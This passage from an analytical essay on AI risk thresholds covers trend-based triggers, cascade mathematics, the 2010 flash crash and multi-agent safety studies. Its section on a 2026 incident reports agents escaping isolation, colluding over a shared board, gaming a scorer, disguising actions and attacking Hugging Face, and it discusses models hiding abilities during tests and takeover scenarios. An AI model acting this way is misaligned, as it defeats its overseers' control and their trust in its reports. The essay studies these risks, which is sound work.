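The limit would be hard to enforce over short periods. Suppose the law allowed a gain of 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic's best internal model gained 4.5 points between September and November, when the limit would have allowed about 2.5. But the interval for a single model's ECI can span seven points, so a regulator could not be confident that the company had broken the law. Over a full year at the same pace, the excess would be about 12 points, which is much easier to detect, but by then the company would have had the extra capability for months.

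The regulator would also need to define a unit of progress. If the law used ECI points, a revision of the index could put a company over or under the limit even if its models had not changed.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about sixfold in that time, and one that doubles every four months would grow 23-fold. So Congress would have to pass the law well before it saw the growth it wanted to prevent.

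### Which trigger for which response?

A trigger set on a trend works better when the response takes a long time to prepare. Laws, inspectors and better security can take years to put in place, so governments have to start on them before anyone can demonstrate the dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy is an example. The company didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all its researchers, but decided a day later that it had met the threshold for acceleration. A trigger that required replacing all the researchers would not yet have been met.

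Trends are also the better choice when nobody has anticipated the worrying ability. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between a loss of 0.68 and 0.70, so nobody can write a test for all of them. But a company can agree to stop and examine its model when the loss reaches that range.

Named abilities work better when people understand how the harm would happen and can respond quickly. If testers convincingly show even once that a model can get past the system monitoring it, the company can stop using that model the same day. Nobody needs to agree on a baseline, wait for a year of scores or find out why progress sped up. A trend would be a poor guide here because two models with the same loss or ECI score can differ in this ability.

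However, a test that reveals an ability is more informative than one that doesn't. A model may hide an ability if it detects that it is being tested, and testers may not know the best way to elicit it. A company therefore shouldn't ignore a steep trend just because tests didn't reveal an ability.

A government could use a trend to decide when to give evaluators access and prepare emergency powers, then use demonstrated abilities to decide when to restrict a particular model. This fits Sarma and colleagues' advice that indicators should prompt a review rather than determine the response. But a review needs a deadline and a default. If research continues by default, every dispute about whether the acceleration is 1.9 or 2.1 gives the company more time. A short default pause until outside evaluators finish their tests gives the company a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

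## How could capable AI cause a whole system to fail, and could it be foreseen?

Pausing one company's model would do little good if the danger came from how thousands of models already in use affect one another. Anthropic's threshold and Pachocki's proposed limit are both based on measurements of a model or a company, so neither would reveal a threshold in the wider system.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that AI agents will meet one another much more often, in places such as shared codebases and markets. It warns that people built today's institutions on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

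### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a sociological study prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attributes the failure of whole systems to two features, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is going wrong. Perrow argued that a system with both features will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

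At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The backup supply didn't help at first, because someone had left its valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it appear shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They could probably have coped with any one of these problems on its own.

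AI could make ordinary organisations more like this. Suppose a hospital uses one model to predict admissions, a second to set staff rotas from those predictions and a third to order drugs. An error in the first would show up as a strange drug order, and the pharmacist who noticed it might not know the cause. If the models also updated their plans every few minutes, the hospital would have little time to trace the error.

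Perrow's theory predicts which kinds of system will have such accidents, but not which failures will combine or when. Critics object that people tend to judge how complex a system was only after it has failed. They also point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have had few serious accidents over long periods, because staff train constantly and can halt an operation if they see a problem. But those organisations learned over decades, on equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

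### Shared models and fast reactions

Organisations that rely on the same model can all fail at once. Suppose 100 banks each use a model that makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more banks go wrong on any given day is less than one in ten million. If the banks share one model and its errors hit all of them together, all 100 go wrong on three or four days a year. In both cases, an average of one bank a day goes wrong, so a regulator who checked each bank's error rate separately would see no difference.

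Speed makes this worse. If automated traders responded to one another once a second, and each wave of sales was 10% larger than the last, the waves would be about 300 times their original size after a minute. A supervisor who needed five minutes to understand the problem and stop trading would act only after 300 rounds, long after the traders had run out of things to sell.

### How a cascade grows

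Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R others, which cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This is the same formula as for neutrons in a nuclear pile. The next table assumes that each component has links to 20 others, and adds the standard deviation, which measures how much cascades vary in size:

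| R | Chance of passing a failure along each link | Expected total failures | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 4.95% | 100 | 970 |

At R = 0.9, about 40% of initial failures cause no others, and the average of ten comes largely from a few big cascades. An operator could therefore see many harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that failures in this system don't spread.

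When the chance of passing on a failure rises from 4.5% to 5%, R reaches 1 and the formula stops giving a finite answer. Above 1, a cascade can reach much of the system. In a large random network with R = 1.1, about four in five initial failures die out, but the rest each reach about 18% of the network. At R = 1.5, those that spread reach nearly 60%. Adding connections has the same effect as weakening barriers. R also passes 1 if the chance stays at 4.5% but each component goes from 20 links to 23.

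So smooth change can end abruptly. A company that connects its agents to three more services may see this as a minor upgrade.

Real systems differ from this calculation. A few components, such as a large cloud provider, may have thousands of links, which makes them much more dangerous than an average component. Operators also disconnect failing parts, which lowers R during a cascade. The calculation is more useful for showing why a threshold can exist than for locating one in a real network.

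### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. According to the US regulators' report that September, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

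High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to recover. By then, the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

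The crash shows that automated systems can drive a market into a state that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can step in. The programs were simple, so a dangerous cascade doesn't require capable AI. More capable programs might recognise an absurdly low price and buy, which would help to stop a crash, or they might all recognise the danger and sell at once.

People still disagree about what caused the crash, though they have a record of every trade. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to it. If experts can't agree on what caused a cascade years afterwards, nobody is likely to predict the exact sequence beforehand. But a safeguard stopped the fall in the futures market, and its designers didn't need to know what would cause such a fall.

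### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A more recent incident involved far more capable systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

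The trouble began with agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and pooled what they found. METR thinks most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

The first message on the main shared board was posted on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined the group within a few hours. The attack started on 11 July. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that this agent had taken over from the board's founder, which was running out of computing budget, so the project could outlast any single agent.

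Communication also made the agents more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they used techniques other agents had shared. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this gain because it depended on communication between agents.

The evidence has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Their data left out some of the communication of the agents under investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, those agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR doesn't know why so many of them stopped early on 12 July.

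This was a break-in by a large group, not a system-wide failure. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% joined the board. But the incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves within days, on a scale their developer didn't intend.

People had foreseen this type of accident but not its form, as Perrow's theory would suggest. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion as one of the main ways groups of AI agents could fail. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five expectations that proved wrong, including that only a few agents had broken out, each acting separately. Cotra had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

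*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites news reports that OpenAI agents had already hijacked a German website in the spring. Those reports appeared only in September, so outsiders couldn't have used the episode as a warning to prepare for what happened in July.

To Cotra, the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could later grow into control of the company. This is a personal judgement, and "halfway" has no agreed scale. It extrapolates from one jump between two kinds of incident, far less data than METR has for time horizons. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra points out that a group trying to fool human investigators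 might leave much less evidence.

### Are teams less safe than single agents?

Two sets of experiments give more controlled evidence. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the safety goal required catching at least 27 cases. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which put the average cost of meeting that goal at $1,445 or more, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

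With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which is about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five or less for the two weakest. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from the first task that teams generally get less safe as models improve. A company also can't work out how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

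Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have found in groups of human bystanders. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger they noticed if it lay outside their part of the job. Averaged over the five models, a single agent beat the team by 24 points on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. This is a correlation, and it was weaker in the news task.

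Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety across the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This raised the sepsis score 32 points above the ordinary team's.

Those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person while drawing on something they all needed, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared each team with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios:

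| Shared resource, with Claude Opus 5 | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, able to communicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details scattered over several calls (urgent patients seen in time and displaced ones rebooked) | 85% | 70% |

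In the computing task, larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Messaging could also hurt performance. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for teams whose agents could, perhaps because all the agents could still read shared patient notes.

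A fourth set of scenarios involved group orders and bookings. One person's special request nearly always reached the agent responsible for placing the order, but the agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

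Both studies show that good behaviour by single agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group, but neither shows a cascade. The groups were small, the failures stayed within one task, and the researchers chose situations where the agents' goals conflicted. Several failures had simple remedies, but these differed between settings, and an open market may have nobody with the authority to appoint a team leader.

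### Decisive and accumulative paths

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that failures like these could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two paths. On the decisive path, which Yudkowsky fears, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

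To illustrate the accumulative path, suppose a society has 100 units of reserves, such as spare electricity, savings and public trust. Each year, disruptions use up ten units and the society rebuilds eight, so reserves fall by two. It could survive a shock that destroys 60 units if the shock came in year 19, when 62 are left, but not in year 21, when 58 are left. An observer who looked only at the final event would blame the shock and overlook the gradual loss of reserves.

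Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have damaged public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario shows how separate problems could make one another worse, but it isn't evidence that they would. It leaves out much of what people would do in the meantime, such as repairing networks or banning unsafe devices. In the calculation above, rebuilding ten units a year instead of eight would stop the decline.

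Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects, and replies that this complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to links that simpler stories ignore. Kasirzadeh also proposes that regulators of different sectors share data to detect when the damage is approaching a critical level. This is a sensible reason to monitor those links, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise the critical level, and Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of warning signals to later research.

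### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a collapse. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes able to fill more of these roles, competition pushes organisations to use it, and those that keep people in charge fall behind.
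3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected them.

None of these steps requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI that seeks power. Productivity and average income might rise throughout, so the usual economic statistics could look excellent.

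Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people's money less. It is less clear whether such institutions would survive if the government also needed no human officials, police or soldiers.

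*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment in itself, because people may still be able to take them back. The loss becomes an existential catastrophe only if no realistic way of reversing it remains. This threshold lies in the surrounding system and would be hard to notice, because a power that nobody tries to use can disappear without any visible event. Governments could check by practising. For example, a tax office could try to process claims without AI for a week each year and record whether it still can.

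### A model of threshold crossings

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect thresholds to the probability of extreme losses. The model has a control parameter α, which could represent computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks, and a critical value α_c. The loss Y is:

Y = 0 if α is below α_c

Y = g(x) if α is at or above α_c

Here x is the state the system jumps to, and g converts that state into a loss. The parameter fluctuates randomly, so there is always some chance that it crosses the line. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is almost the same as the probability of crossing the line.

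This is true in one simple case. Suppose α follows a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 10, and every crossing causes at least $1 trillion of damage. The chance of losing that much is then the chance of crossing, about 2.3%. A modest rise in the mean, to 8.5, nearly triples that chance to 6.7%, which is a good reason to keep well away from a known threshold.

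The general result is less secure. To prove it, Perrier assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold from above. But if the loss is greatest just above the threshold and shrinks as α rises further, only a narrow band of α values produces the largest losses. As the loss considered grows, the chance of landing in that band falls towards zero rather than towards the chance of crossing the threshold.

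The paper's main example violates the assumption. In it, x grows with the square root of α − α_c, so x changes only slightly when α barely exceeds α_c. If the loss in billions of dollars is 100 × √(α − 10), it exceeds $100 billion only when α exceeds 11. If α has a mean of 8, the chance of that is about 0.13%, far below the 2.3% chance that α exceeds the threshold of 10.

Applying the model to AI would also require specifying what α is, where the threshold lies and how often α takes extreme values. The paper has no data on any of these. Placing the threshold at 10 when it is 9.5 would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three. So the model explains why a threshold would matter, but it can't help anyone find one.

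### Would warning signs from ecology work?

Ecologists have a method that doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. Near some tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple version is:

x(next) = φ × x(now) + a new random disturbance

Here x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. As φ approaches 1, recovery slows and fluctuations grow:

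| φ | Steps until 95% of a disturbance has gone | Variance, relative to φ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | About 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | About 28 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | About 300 | 50 |

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a whole lake in an experiment published in 2011. They gradually added predatory fish to change the food web, and compared the lake with a nearby lake they left alone. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

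The method works best when a system drifts slowly towards its threshold and researchers have many measurements from before it gets there. Systems that depend on AI may not meet either condition. A software update can change every copy of a model overnight, and the OpenAI agents launched an attack three days after their first shared message. An AI that hid its intentions, as in Yudkowsky's example, would also show no slow recovery beforehand.

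Financial markets are probably a closer comparison than lakes. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found that prices became more variable before major US stock market crashes, but they did not find that prices recovered more slowly from small disturbances. Rising variability is a weaker signal, because markets often become volatile without crashing.

A more direct method is to estimate R from incident records. If 100 separate incidents affect 1,000 components in total, then 900 of those failures were caused by other failures, and R is about 0.9. If each component has 20 links, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. That is precise enough to justify action, provided the network didn't change while the incidents accumulated. This method requires organisations to report small failures and trace how they spread, which AI companies don't routinely do. If they had to report even harmless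 incidents, regulators could see whether cascades were getting larger.

### Preparing for failures nobody predicted

If the details of a failure are hard to predict, it may be better to limit the damage from any failure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace of that change will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by AI's abilities. They see stability during this period as coming partly from existing institutions that nonetheless need serious reform.

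The cascade formula supports part of their case. If better barriers cut the chance of passing on a failure from 5% to 2.5%, R falls from 1 to 0.5 and a cascade averages two failures, including the first. The barriers work whether the first failure was a hacked model, a faulty update or a fire. Organisations could also keep spare suppliers, use different models for the same job, or make sure staff can work without AI for a few days.

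The argument that society has time to do this is weaker in some industries than in others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt new AI methods decades after their invention. It gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. Software developers have adopted AI much faster. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one AI coding tool will write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, by the end of 2026. Faults in that code could reach hospitals and power grids even if their operators are cautious about using AI themselves.

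Resilience also costs money every year, while its benefits are visible only in a crisis. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favors resilience over measures such as restricting which models companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

Safeguards can cause new problems, as Perrow warned. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent morning triggered nearly 1,300 of these pauses, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Because the market recovered, regulators were able to learn from the mistake and adjust the rules.

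The main limit of the argument from resilience is that an AI that wanted to do harm could attack the spare suppliers and backup plans first. Yudkowsky expects the decisive failure to leave nobody able to recover. Resilience protects well against accidents and many attacks by people, but much less well against an opponent that understands the defences better than their designers do.

### From disruption to extinction

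None of the evidence so far comes close to showing that AI could cause human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and as existential if humanity could never recover its potential. The flash crash and the July incident were far below even the catastrophic level.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes further. In extinction, everyone dies. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have no real influence over the future. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another.

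They also break the route from an accident to an existential outcome into stages. The AI must cause serious real-world effects, these must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and recovery must fail too. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 3%. At 90% each, it is 59%. The steps aren't independent, because a communications failure, for example, would hamper both intervention and recovery. But the calculation shows how much depends on the later steps, for which the experiments and incidents provide almost no evidence.

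Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain what would kill people everywhere, in all the different conditions they live in. A collapse of finance or electricity could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors who could farm and rebuild.

Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, but argues that today's world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how far a disruption can spread, but it is poor evidence of permanent collapse because trade and everyday life largely recovered within a few years.

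The decisive path avoids some of these difficulties because an AI that set out to kill everyone could look for survivors, unlike a failing power grid. Assessing it requires different evidence, about whether AI will have such goals and be able to act on them. The July incident is relevant because the agents knowingly went beyond their tasks and some disguised what they had done. But they were trying to pass a test, and much stronger evidence would be needed to show that AI would try to eliminate humanity or could succeed.
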